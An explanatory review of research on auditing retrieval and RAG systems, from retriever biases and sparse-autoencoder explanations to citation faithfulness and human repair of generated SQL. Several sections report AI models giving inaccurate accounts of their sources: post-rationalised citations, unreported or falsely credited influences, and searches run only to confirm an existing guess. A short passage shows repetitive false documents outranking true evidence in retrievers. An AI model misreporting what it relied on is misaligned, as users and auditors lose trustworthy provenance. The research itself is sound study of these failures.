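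The question encoder is the more likely cause. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) froze the passage embeddings in 20 datasets and used the known answers to search for the best possible embedding of each question. On nearly every dataset, these embeddings could reach at least 95% recall. Real encoders rarely exceeded 50% and often stayed below 25%. After extra training on LIMIT, one large encoder had perfect recall on its training questions but only 6.8% on new questions about the same 46 people.

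The 95% figure is a generous upper limit. If a question has one relevant passage and all embeddings have the same length, using a copy of that passage's embedding for the question always ranks the passage first. The limit therefore shows that a suitable embedding exists, not that an encoder could produce it from the question's wording. The number of dimensions can still matter when embeddings are small. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on product search that tested embeddings of up to 384 dimensions, attributes 40.2% of 500 failed searches to having too few dimensions.

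Keyword search also has weaknesses. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the descriptions with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89%, compared with 38.9% for one of the embedding models. In *Generative Retrieval Overcomes Limitations of Dense Retrieval but Struggles with Identifier Ambiguity*, Bracher (2026) added simple misleading documents to LIMIT, and BM25 then found only 21% of the correct descriptions in its first two results. After a failed keyword search, a user could at least try another word, but a dense retriever gives no such hint about what to change. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) found, however, that dense retrievers' failures cluster around particular entities and that simple models can predict which ones. If Tindra were one of those entities, retrieval would repeatedly fail for questions about it.

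### Short, early and literal matches

Irrelevant features of a passage can also outweigh the answer. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of documents that both contained the answer but differed in one respect, and compared their scores on 250 questions.

| Bias | Higher average score | Lower average score |
|---|---|---|
| Brevity | the answer sentence alone | the same sentence followed by other text |
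| Position | the answer sentence at the start | the answer sentence at the end |
| Literal match | the name as spelled in the question ("Seyhun") | another form of the name ("Houshang Seyhoun") |
| Repetition | extra sentences that repeat the subject's name | extra sentences that don't |

In a further test, only one document in each pair contained the answer. For example, when the question was who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, one document repeated the title twice and then mentioned the game's mixed reviews. The other stated that Ubisoft published it, but placed that sentence between two blocks of unrelated text. Random guessing would pick the document with the answer half the time. Six retrievers with one embedding per text scored that document higher in only 0.4% to 2.4% of the 250 pairs, and the best system tested did so in 8.0%.

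Fayyaz and colleagues designed this test to combine several weaknesses, so it does not show how often ordinary searches fail. Many people would also doubt that a document was relevant if eight unrelated sentences surrounded the answer. Still, the result matters for anyone who can be harmed by a manipulated source. When the researchers added a false answer to the repetitive document, the retrievers scored that document above the true evidence every time. A short web page that repeated "Tindra" and gave the wrong city could likewise outrank a long article that mentions Bergen halfway down.

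### Explaining a score through words

Fayyaz and colleagues first noticed these biases with DecompX, a method that splits an embedding into a part for each token (a word or piece of a word). Multiplying the parts for a question by the parts for a passage shows how much each pair of tokens added to the score. In one failed search, the name "Gomez" in the question did not match "Gomes" in the passage.

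This kind of explanation does not reduce retrieval accuracy, since the retriever stays the same. The controlled pairs provided some evidence that the explanations were accurate. The researchers inspected 60 failures, formed hypotheses about what had gone wrong, and confirmed those patterns by editing documents. But the experiments tested general tendencies, so an individual explanation could still be misleading. Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) add in *Xetrieval* that token contributions make it hard to identify the ideas behind a match, because one idea may be spread over many words.

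Another approach is to build a retriever whose score already consists of token matches. ColBERT and similar multi-vector systems keep a separate embedding for every token. For each token in the question, they find the most similar token in the passage, then add up these best similarities. With invented values for the question about Tindra:

| Token in the question | Best match in the Bergen passage | Best match in the Stavanger passage |
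|---|---|---|
| Tindra | "Tindra", 0.9 | "start-up", 0.4 |
| based | "moved", 0.6 | "headquarters", 0.9 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.3 |

The Bergen passage now comes first, and the table shows exactly why. The table does not show what made the embedding for "moved" similar to the one for "based", because the embedding for "moved" also reflects the words around it.

The main drawback of multi-vector systems is storage, because one passage may need hundreds of embeddings. However, they are often more accurate. One found 65% of the correct descriptions on LIMIT, and Wikum and colleagues measured a recall of 0.998 on new questions after extra training. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some collections a single embedding per text would have to be exponentially large to rank everything correctly, while a multi-vector system would not. The biases can still affect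 multi-vector systems. ColBERTv2, for example, chose the document with the answer in only 7.6% of the Ubisoft-style pairs.

### Learned sparse vectors

A learned sparse retriever represents each text as a list of word weights, most of them zero. Unlike BM25, it uses a neural network to choose the weights, and it can give weight to words that the text does not contain. For example, it might give some weight to "based" in a passage about Tindra's "headquarters". As with BM25, the score is a sum over named words, so a developer can print it in full.

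*Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) compares several retrievers on a large set of web search questions, using MRR within the first ten results. BM25 scored 0.183, the learned sparse retriever SPLADE 0.340, and the dense retriever SimLM 0.411. On the 988 questions for which BM25 did not have the correct passage in its first 1,000 results, SPLADE scored 0.106 and SimLM 0.185. The retrievers with readable scores were therefore less accurate than SimLM here, though Park and colleagues note that newer versions of SPLADE are more accurate than the one tested.

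SPLADE computes its ranking from the word weights, so they need no separate test of whether they match it. The weights would not reliably explain why SimLM chose a passage, and they don't show why SPLADE's network gave a passage weight for a word that is not in the passage.

### Finding concepts inside an embedding

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to name what a dense embedding contains. The autoencoder converts the embedding into a much longer list of entries, called features, only a few of which are active. It is trained to rebuild the original embedding from those features. A language model reads the texts that activate each feature most strongly and writes a short description of what they have in common.

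Park and colleagues trained such autoencoders on SimLM's embeddings of about 8.8 million passages and half a million questions. In one example, a question used the word "womb" and the correct passage used "uterus". BM25 missed the passage, but both texts activated a feature described as "Uterine anatomy and health significance". Other shared features were much vaguer, such as "Concept of elevation and progress".

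The researchers searched with the rebuilt embeddings to see how much information the features lost. They also tested whether each feature had a clear meaning by giving a language model ten passages and asking it to pick out the one that did not activate the feature.

| Active features per text | MRR with rebuilt embeddings | Odd passage identified |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.328 | 85.9% |
| 64 | 0.347 | 80.8% |
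| 128 | 0.371 | 76.4% |
| Original SimLM | 0.411 | – |

More features preserved more of the retriever's accuracy but were harder to interpret. Even using 128 features lost about a tenth of the original score, so the explanation was missing some of what determined SimLM's rankings.

People then saw a question, two passages and their features, and had to say which passage SimLM had ranked higher. They were right at least 90% of the time. They could have guessed by choosing the more relevant passage, and the main results include no group that worked without the features. The most convincing evidence is that people still identified the higher-ranked passage 92.1% of the time when SimLM had ranked a passage not marked as correct above the correct one. Some of those passages may have been relevant but unmarked, which would have made the task easier.

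Predicting a ranking also does not show what caused it. Cai and colleagues tested causes more directly by removing features from the passage's original embedding and scoring it again. Removing features that the question and passage shared lowered their similarity on all seven datasets, as expected, since the method selects what the two texts have in common. Two other results are more informative. The drop was larger on average than for an ordinary autoencoder with the same number of features, and removing features found only in the passage raised the similarity. The test covered whole sets of features, so it does not confirm the effect of each one.

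The Xetrieval system finds extra features by predicting the embeddings of a passage's summary, a description of its purpose, or questions and answers based on it. For a question about Marx's theory of profit, it listed three features shared with a passage about wage labour. Only one was active in the passage's original embedding. The feature for "surplus value and capitalist profit" came from the predicted embeddings, even though the passage mentions surplus value. An auditor would want features from predicted embeddings to be labelled, since the retriever scored only the original embedding.

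Xetrieval explains the ranking without changing it, so accuracy stays the same. Searching with the features themselves makes the explanation match how passages are ranked, but it changes the ranking. Park and colleagues did this with a formula modelled on BM25 that adds up shared features instead of shared words. It scored 0.368, higher than SPLADE but lower than SimLM.

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, reduced that loss for medical search by training the autoencoder to match questions with relevant passages as well as to rebuild embeddings. They measured ranking quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results. On questions from the dataset used for training, one encoder's original embeddings scored 53.06, and a retrained version without sparse features scored 61.87. The sparse versions with 128 or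 256 active features kept at least 94% of the retrained score, so they also scored higher than the original. However, they explain the new ranking, which can differ from the original encoder's.

In one of their examples, the question was what laboratory monitoring newborns need while taking retinoid drugs, and how often. The passage with a monitoring schedule ranked 23rd, below one that said only that the frequency of monitoring varied widely. Features for laboratories, retinoids and surveillance raised the score of the unhelpful passage, while the feature for infant health favoured the one with the schedule. A system that kept only the top 20 passages would have lost the answer, but a developer could use the explanation to see which features were responsible.

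It is harder to show that changing a feature would fix such a mistake. Bouchacourt and Brison criticise an experiment in which Kang and colleagues (2025) strengthened certain features to improve search results. The experiment used the same correct passages to choose the features and to measure the improvement, so it did not show that anyone could find the right features without already knowing which passages were correct. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing features on 30% of the questions and testing them on the rest. Strengthening the chosen features maintained or improved results on most datasets, but not on a collection of short, varied tweets.

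All the autoencoder methods require access to the embeddings. If a company's search provider returns only a ranked list, the company can save the list but cannot use these methods to explain it.

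## Whether a written answer came from the passages or the model's memory

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software puts the retrieved passages and the question into one prompt, and a language model writes the answer, usually with numbered markers that cite the passages. Nothing in how the model writes guarantees that a sentence came from the passage cited beside it, even though the citation makes it look that way.

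The model writes each token by calculating a probability for every possible next token, using both the prompt and the weights it learned in training. Its parametric memory is whatever it can state from those weights without any retrieved text. Suppose a RAG system retrieves the passage about Tindra's move to Bergen and writes "Tindra is based in Bergen", citing that passage. If the training data included news about Tindra, the model might have written "Bergen" without the passage. The passage and the training data both affect the probability of "Bergen", and ordinary RAG software doesn't record how much each contributed. The model predicts the citation marker too, so the marker isn't a record of which passage the model used.

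### Correct citations and faithful citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) applies the distinction between support and provenance to individual citations. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

Their example is the answer "The capital of Germany is Berlin". A model could take this from a passage that contains the same sentence, or produce it from memory and then cite the passage because it matches the answer. They call the second process post-rationalisation. The user would see the same answer and citation in both cases. In a cruder form, the model would cite a passage about Berlin's night-life merely because it contains the word "Berlin".

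To test for this, they used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that its developer trained specifically for RAG. They took a short phrase that the model had written with a citation, added it to a different passage, and asked again. When the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered passage for it in 12% of cases if that passage was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but the model had not cited it before.

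Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a control that had no added words. The control revealed a flaw in the version of the test that adds the phrase to a passage the model already cites for something else. If any citation of that passage counts, the control rate is 100%, so a high rate reflects only how the researchers chose the passage. For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate was essentially zero, and adding the phrase led the model to cite them for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on questions about web text.

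In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

This shows that a citation can follow surface wording, but not that the answer came from memory, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the cartoon passage did contain the added words, so citing it could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

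They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one was 3.0 percentage points worse on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. The lack of improvement isn't surprising, since an agent received the full reward for a correct answer even if it cited the wrong passage.

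### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the citation decision inside Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question twice, once with a document that answers it and once with a document about something else. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the relevant document said that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the model's preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence:

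```
score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)
```

Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one, and 1 after copying one component's values into the irrelevant run. The score is 3/6, so the component restores half of the difference.

The citing behaviour depended heavily on whether the question and the document named the same thing. The question contained the word "Uganda" in both runs, yet changing the model's internal values at that word was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The early layers had apparently marked the word as also occurring in the document. The internal values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences. van Dort and Heuss concluded that citing may run in parallel with answering and may not depend on how the model produced the answer.

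Multiplying the output of the components that promote citation by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on answer accuracy. A developer could therefore make a model cite more often without changing where its answers come from.

The evidence comes from one model that was given one document at a time, and the researchers did not trace how the model produced its answers. The irrelevant documents also differed from the relevant ones in both subject and fact. A document that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital would have shown more clearly whether a matching name is enough. A detector built on particular components might also be fragile. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which components that favoured context and those that favoured memory switched roles after a slight change in how strongly context and memory conflicted.

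### Changing a fact and asking again

A more direct test is to make the passages disagree with the model's memory. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, did this with value substitution:

1. Find a number, often a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages.
2. Replace it with a false number throughout the passages, including their titles.
3. Ask the same question again.
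4. Label the new answer "from the passages" if it contains the false number and "from memory" if it contains the original.

They discarded answers with neither number, and cases in which the number was part of the question.

When asked who played Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Jerry Reed played him in the 1977 film and cited three of the passages, although the edited passages gave the year as 1952. When the researchers changed the release year of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model repeated that year and cited the passages, so its citations correctly identified the source of the wrong date.

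The main experiment used 800 factual questions, five passages per question, and six open models. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of the claims tested | Memory claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
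| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

The rate generally rose with size among the Qwen models, although the differences between the three largest are less certain. Llama-3.1-8B had nearly twice the rate of the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is not the only influence.

The four models above 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims from memory and 93% to 98% of the claims from the passages, so readers can tell almost nothing about a claim's origin from whether it has a citation. The citations on the memory claims were wrong, because the researchers had removed the original number from every passage. The two smallest models often failed to use the citation format.

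Situations like this test occur in ordinary use. If Tindra moved again and someone updated the company's page, a model that answered from memory would still write "Bergen" and might cite the updated page as its source.

### What the percentages depend on

The rates changed with how far the researchers moved each date.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
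| 18 to 40 years (the main experiment) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model to reject a date that is 150 years too early. Abbas and colleagues therefore describe the measure as resistance to contradicting evidence, which shows where an answer came from only when the false value is plausible. The results for the smallest change are probably the best guide to ordinary use.

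Qwen2.5-7B's rate also varied with the prompt, from 5.4% with no worked examples of the citation format to 12.6% with four. Changing the number of passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

An earlier version of the experiment overstated how often the models answered from memory, because it edited the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could have "2029" in its text, and a model that took 2016 from the title would be counted as answering from memory. Correcting this reduced the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers found the mistake when people checked a sample of the labels. Unedited titles caused 15 of the 18 disagreements between the checkers and the labels.

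After the correction, three annotators judged 120 answers from the 14B model without seeing the labels. When a majority agreed on a verdict, it matched the label 82.8% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other slightly less often, in 75% to 81% of cases. The majority differed from the label on 20 items, and on 18 of these the annotators chose memory while the label was "from the passages".

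Most of those 18 answers repeated the false number while noting that it looked wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the 14B model gave the edited year, 2029, and added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. About a quarter of its answers gave both numbers and also questioned the source. The experiment counted these as coming from the passages, and leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Such an answer is arguably more useful to an auditor than either label, because it shows both numbers and the conflict between them.

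Other substitution experiments have produced very different figures. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares a 2021 study, in which models kept the memorised answer 47% of the time, with a 2024 study in which they followed the altered text 96% of the time. The earlier study swapped only a name, while the later one supplied fluent text arguing for the false answer. When a third study gave models 50 to 100 passages, they used the memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time. The rate at which language models answer from memory varies with the test conditions, so any published figure should be reported with them.

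The figures from Abbas and colleagues also cover only claims with a number to replace. About 70% of the answers in the main experiment contained such a claim, compared with 16.5% of the answers to a set of questions that call for long explanations. Between 19% and 24% of the records had no label because the answer contained neither the original number nor its replacement.

### Can software detect an answer from memory?

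Running every question twice with edited passages would be slow, so Abbas and colleagues tested whether faster checks could predict the labels. They measured this with ROC AUC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random claim from memory a higher suspicion score than a random claim from the passages. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector checks | Mean ROC AUC |
|---|---|
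| Predictions with and without the passages, at the disputed number | 0.79 |
| Predictions with and without the passages, over the whole sentence | 0.67 to 0.70 |
| The answer's probability before and after deleting one passage | 0.61 |
| Whether any passage entails the claim | 0.51 |

Entailment checking uses a separate model to judge whether a claim follows from a passage. Abbas and colleagues attribute its failure to post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then picks a passage that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check.

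That argument holds for ordinary passages, where a perfect checker would find support whether or not the model had used the passage, but it doesn't explain this result. The checker was given the edited passages, none of which contained the number in a memory claim, so it should have found a contradiction. Instead, it gave memory claims from Qwen2.5-7B a slightly higher average score than the other claims. The experiment therefore shows that the checker missed altered numbers. Three other entailment models did little better. A checker that detected the altered numbers would do well on this test but still couldn't detect post-rationalisation in ordinary use.

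The best detectors compare the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed number. Suppose an answer gives 2021 as the year Tindra moved. If the model gives "2021" a probability of 0.02 without the passages and 0.95 with them, the passages almost certainly supplied the year. If the two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.95, the model could have produced the year without the passages, and the detector flags the claim as suspicious. One of the two best versions made the same comparison using entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

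In this example the probability with the passages is 0.95 in both cases. Abbas and colleagues found the same problem in practice, where signals calculated only with the passages present were no better than chance on five of the six models. A developer who logged only the model's confidence while it wrote an answer would not have recorded the useful information. The study did not test methods that inspect the model's internal values.

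The method needs only two passes through the model and doesn't require generating a new answer. However, the score of 0.79 assumes that the detector is given the number to examine. When it had to check every number in an answer from Qwen2.5-7B, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

A larger problem is that the detector measures what the model could have written from memory, which may differ from what it used. For 220 of the claims, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages, but it still followed the edited passages in 191 of them. The detector's score on those 220 claims was only 0.65.

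### Why deleting a passage answers a different question

*ContextCite* is a method for finding which sentences in a prompt led to a statement. It deletes random sets of sentences and measures how probable the original statement is each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

```
log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d
```

Here *p* is the probability of the statement, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it has been deleted. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. If a model wrote a statement from memory, deleting sentences should have little effect on *p*, so every weight should be close to zero.

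On Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite scored 0.507 at separating memory claims from passage claims. The test covered only one model and 35 memory claims, and the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so the method might be slightly better than chance. ContextCite was designed to predict the effect of removing parts of the context, which this test didn't measure.

Deleting a passage can have little effect on an answer even if the model took the answer from that passage. In an invented example, a model answers a question about Tindra with the city "Bergen". If only one passage mentions Bergen and the model has no memory of Tindra, deleting the passage makes "Bergen" much less likely. If three passages mention Bergen, deleting one changes little, because the other two still supply it. If the model also has Bergen in memory, deleting all three may change little, even if the model copied the city from one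 of them. A small drop in the answer's probability therefore doesn't mean the passage played no part. *ProvenAI* (2026), which labels documents by their influence on an answer, gives a similar warning about its own "low influence" verdict.

Deletion removes evidence without offering the model a competing answer. Substitution changes "Bergen" to, say, "Trondheim" in every passage, so the passages conflict with the model's memory. This gives a clearer result, but it only shows which source the model follows when the two disagree. In the original run they agreed, and either could have been enough. In 191 claims, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages instead of giving a number it could have recalled, but that doesn't prove that the passages supplied the number in the original run.

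### When is a warning worth showing?

Even an imperfect detector could be useful if a system warned users about suspicious claims. Whether this pays depends on precision, the share of flagged claims that really came from memory, and on how harmful the two possible mistakes are. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost *c*. A correct flag avoids a miss and saves *c*, while a wrong flag costs 1, so the average gain per flag is

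```
precision × c − (1 − precision) = precision × (1 + c) − 1
```

This is positive only if precision is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). The highest precision that Abbas and colleagues measured was 0.45, for the 14B model. With 100 flags at that precision, 45 are right and 55 are wrong:

| Cost of a miss (*c*) | Precision needed | Net gain from 100 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45 − 55 = −10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 90 − 55 = +35 |
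| 5 | 0.17 | 225 − 55 = +170 |

When a miss and a false flag were equally bad, flagging was worse than not flagging for all six models. For the model with the highest precision, 0.45, flagging helped once a miss was about 1.2 times as bad as a false flag. The other models had lower precision, so a miss had to be worse than that before flagging helped. When a miss was three times as bad as a false flag, the best flagging policy reduced the weighted total of misses and false flags by 32% for the 14B model, by 7% and 3% for two others, and not at all for the remaining three.

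Precision is low mainly because few claims come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims do, and a detector catches half of them while wrongly flagging a tenth of the rest. It flags 40 claims correctly and 92 wrongly, so its precision is 0.30. A detector can therefore rank claims fairly well and still produce mostly false alarms.

Choosing *c* requires a judgement about how the system will be used. After a false flag, someone has to check a sound citation, which may take a minute. An unflagged claim from memory may do little harm if the cited passage happens to support it. It could do much more harm in a system that answers questions about prices or drug doses, where people expect the answer to change as soon as someone updates the document.

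### Larger and newer models

All six models date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. If resistance to edited passages kept rising with model size, today's largest models would resist them more often, but Abbas and colleagues did not test this. Their detectors need token probabilities with and without the passages, which they say closed frontier models don't expose. The substitution test needs only control over what the model receives. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how document presentation affects citations, shows that such control is possible with GPT-5.4. The researchers replayed recorded search sessions with live search switched off and changed one detail of a retrieved document, such as its position or text. Software confirmed that nothing else had changed, and all 452 planned trials ran successfully.

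The evidence on frontier models is less direct. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested systems on scientific questions. GPT-5.5 had the highest score for answer relevance, 0.756, but scored only 0.417 for citation faithfulness. The paper concludes that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from pre-trained knowledge when the passages were noisy. But the faithfulness score measures whether the passages support the claims, so a low value could also mean that the models misread the passages.

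The origin of an answer is clearer when a model doesn't search at all. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested models with search tools on producing reference entries for papers. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12.2% of the popular papers, which an ordinary tool-use log would show. But *Glasseek* (2026) warns that strong agents may search only to confirm a guess they already have. The log would then contain a real search and a supporting page, even though the agent had its answer before searching.

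Frontier models can also rely too heavily on the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained plausible but conflicting information.

Claude Sonnet showed the opposite tendency in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026). When a source contradicted the model's memory, the model reported the source as written only 66.7% of the time, and 10.3% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. In its reasoning, it judged whether the source was credible. In a substitution test, such a model might keep the original number because it had processed the passage and rejected it, rather than because it had ignored it.

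A simpler approach is to ask the model what it relied on. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven frontier models this way, with user suggestions instead of retrieved passages. Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on. A prompt might include "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They counted the suggestion as influential if the model answered X with it but gave that answer at most once in four attempts without it.

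Most models rarely mentioned the suggestions that had influenced their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 named an influential suggestion in 10% of cases and GPT-6.1-sol in 17%. GPT-5.5 did so in 55%, but it also credited with influence 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Models can also make the opposite error, crediting search results that did not change their answers. The small open model Qwen3-8B credited a result presented as coming from a web search in 94% of cases where the result had changed its answer, but also in 49% of cases where it had not. A RAG system that behaved this way would often cite passages that had not affected its answer.

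Training can improve models' reports of what influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues reran questions, removing one piece of information at a time, and trained models to state whether the answer had changed. Their score averaged the share of influential items that a model credited and the share of other items that it left out, so guessing scores 0.5. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions. For passages written to argue for a wrong answer, which the training had not included, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

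The trained model was still wrong in about one response in six. Its training labels also come from deleting passages and checking whether the answer changes, so a passage that agrees with the model's memory counts as having no influence even if the model used it. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "relied on: none" as proof that an answer came from the model's own knowledge. For high-stakes uses, they recommend also rerunning the model with each source removed in turn.

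## What people do with the sources and explanations they are shown

Developers can rerun a model without each of its sources in turn, but most people who receive an answer have only what appears beside it, such as a query, matching rows of data, a written explanation or a few numbered citations. Sun and colleagues warned in 2020 that these readers might mistake a guess for a stored fact.

No published experiment seems to have directly compared how well the same people audit answers from an exact query and from a soft system, with some wrong answers from each. Small studies, mostly of people with technical training, have tested whether participants can find and fix mistakes in generated queries, and larger studies of the public have measured how citations affect trust. The participants, tasks and measurements all differ, so a better result in one group of studies would not show that one kind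 of system is easier to audit.

### The closest thing to a direct comparison

Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, compared explanations from four systems that answer questions about tables. One system writes a single SQL query. Another, Plan-of-SQLs (POS), splits the question into small steps and runs a short query for each. In the other two, DATER and Chain-of-Table, software narrows down the table, then a language model reads what is left and writes the answer.

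The participants were 32 computer science students. They saw a table, a statement about it and one system's explanation, but not the system's verdict. They had to predict whether the system had judged the statement true or false, so guessing would be right about half the time.

| System | What produces the final answer | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Single SQL query | SQL | 83.7% |
| Chain-of-Table | language model | 84.3% |
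| DATER | language model | 86.5% |
| POS | SQL, in small steps | 93.0% |

The single query had the lowest score even though its answer came entirely from SQL. Exact execution alone therefore didn't make a system easy to follow, and breaking the work into readable steps probably mattered more. The comparison is imperfect because students chose which system's explanations to read and could come back for more sessions.

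People can also predict a system's answer without noticing that it is wrong. Someone could follow the mistaken query about Mira's own home, correctly predict "Stavanger", and never notice that the question was about her companies.

Nguyen and colleagues used only language models as judges when they tested whether explanations expose errors. GPT-4o correctly judged whether an answer was right 72.9% of the time with POS's explanations and 56.0% with the single query. But POS answers about four in five of these questions correctly, so if the test had the usual mix of right and wrong answers, a judge that approved everything would have scored about 80%. The result suggests that some explanations are better than others, but not that any would help a person catch many mistakes.

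### Repairing a query

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people SQL queries that AI models had written incorrectly. Nine were novices, ten had intermediate skills and seven were experienced. In 45 minutes they worked through an average of 22 queries each, sometimes editing the SQL directly and sometimes using one of three aids.

| Method | Queries fixed correctly | Average time per correct fix |
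|---|---|---|
| Editing the SQL directly | 55% | 110 seconds |
| Step-by-step explanation with sample results | 56% | 111 seconds |
| Diagram of the query | 60% | 116 seconds |
| Chatbot that asks about the query | 53% | 129 seconds |

Differences in accuracy as large as these would often arise by chance (p = 0.82). On easy queries, direct editing was clearly the fastest, at 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 seconds for the aids. On hard queries, people succeeded 36% of the time with the step-by-step explanation and 21% without any aid, but the study was too small to show whether that gap was real.

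Every query in this study was wrong, so the study measured how well people repair errors, not how often they notice them without a warning. The comparison was also not fully random, because Ning and colleagues counted an attempt as direct editing when the participant ignored the available aid.

*Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a much better result with a tool called STEPS. It explains each part of a query in a plain sentence that the user can edit. When the user edits a sentence, STEPS rewrites only the matching part of the query. A similar tool for Mira's KB might display "Return the city where Mira is based", and the user could change this to "Return the cities where Mira's companies are based" without knowing any SPARQL.

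The 24 participants used three tools and had ten minutes with each to do eight tasks. The comparison tools were DIY, which explains a query step by step and offers corrections in drop-down menus, and MISP, a chatbot. Ning and colleagues tested both, among other aids.

| Tool | Tasks completed | Completed correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
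| MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |

People who had never used SQL did about as well as those who had, although only four participants were experts. This is the most encouraging result for lay users of hard systems. However, nobody in this study could edit the SQL directly, so it did not compare STEPS with direct editing, which the earlier aids had failed to beat. People also started from their own question and a newly generated query that may already have been correct.

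Tian and colleagues also simulated a user who noticed every error and described each correction perfectly. The final queries were right about 97% of the time, compared with 86% for real people. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the simulation used more questions and had no time limit, but some of the gap probably comes from errors that people missed.

*SQLucid* (2024), a later tool from the same group, had similar results. In a pilot study, three people found it slow and cumbersome to match written explanations with the data, so the tool also highlights the relevant parts of the database. Ipeirotis and Zheng report in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) that the 30 participants in the SQLucid study reached 85% accuracy with it, compared with 67% for DIY and 56% for MISP. This supports the earlier finding, but a replication by researchers who had not built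 the tool would be more convincing.

### Wrong queries with believable results

Ipeirotis and Zheng ran an experiment with 20 people who already knew SQL. Ten used a commercial product in which GPT-4o wrote the SQL, and ten wrote it by hand. Each had the same 12 questions, with hints about which columns to use. The product always showed the generated query, and users could edit it before running it.

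The people with AI help took 31% less time per question but answered only 46% correctly, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own queries. With so few participants, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In one session with AI help, the product timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that participant the score with AI help was 50%.

In both groups, most wrong answers came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible result. This was true of 34 of the 65 wrong answers from people with AI help and 26 of the 43 from people who wrote their own SQL. For one question, people had to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people using the AI product submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. Anyone who knew SQL could have seen the problem in the query, but 39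 is a believable number of authors.

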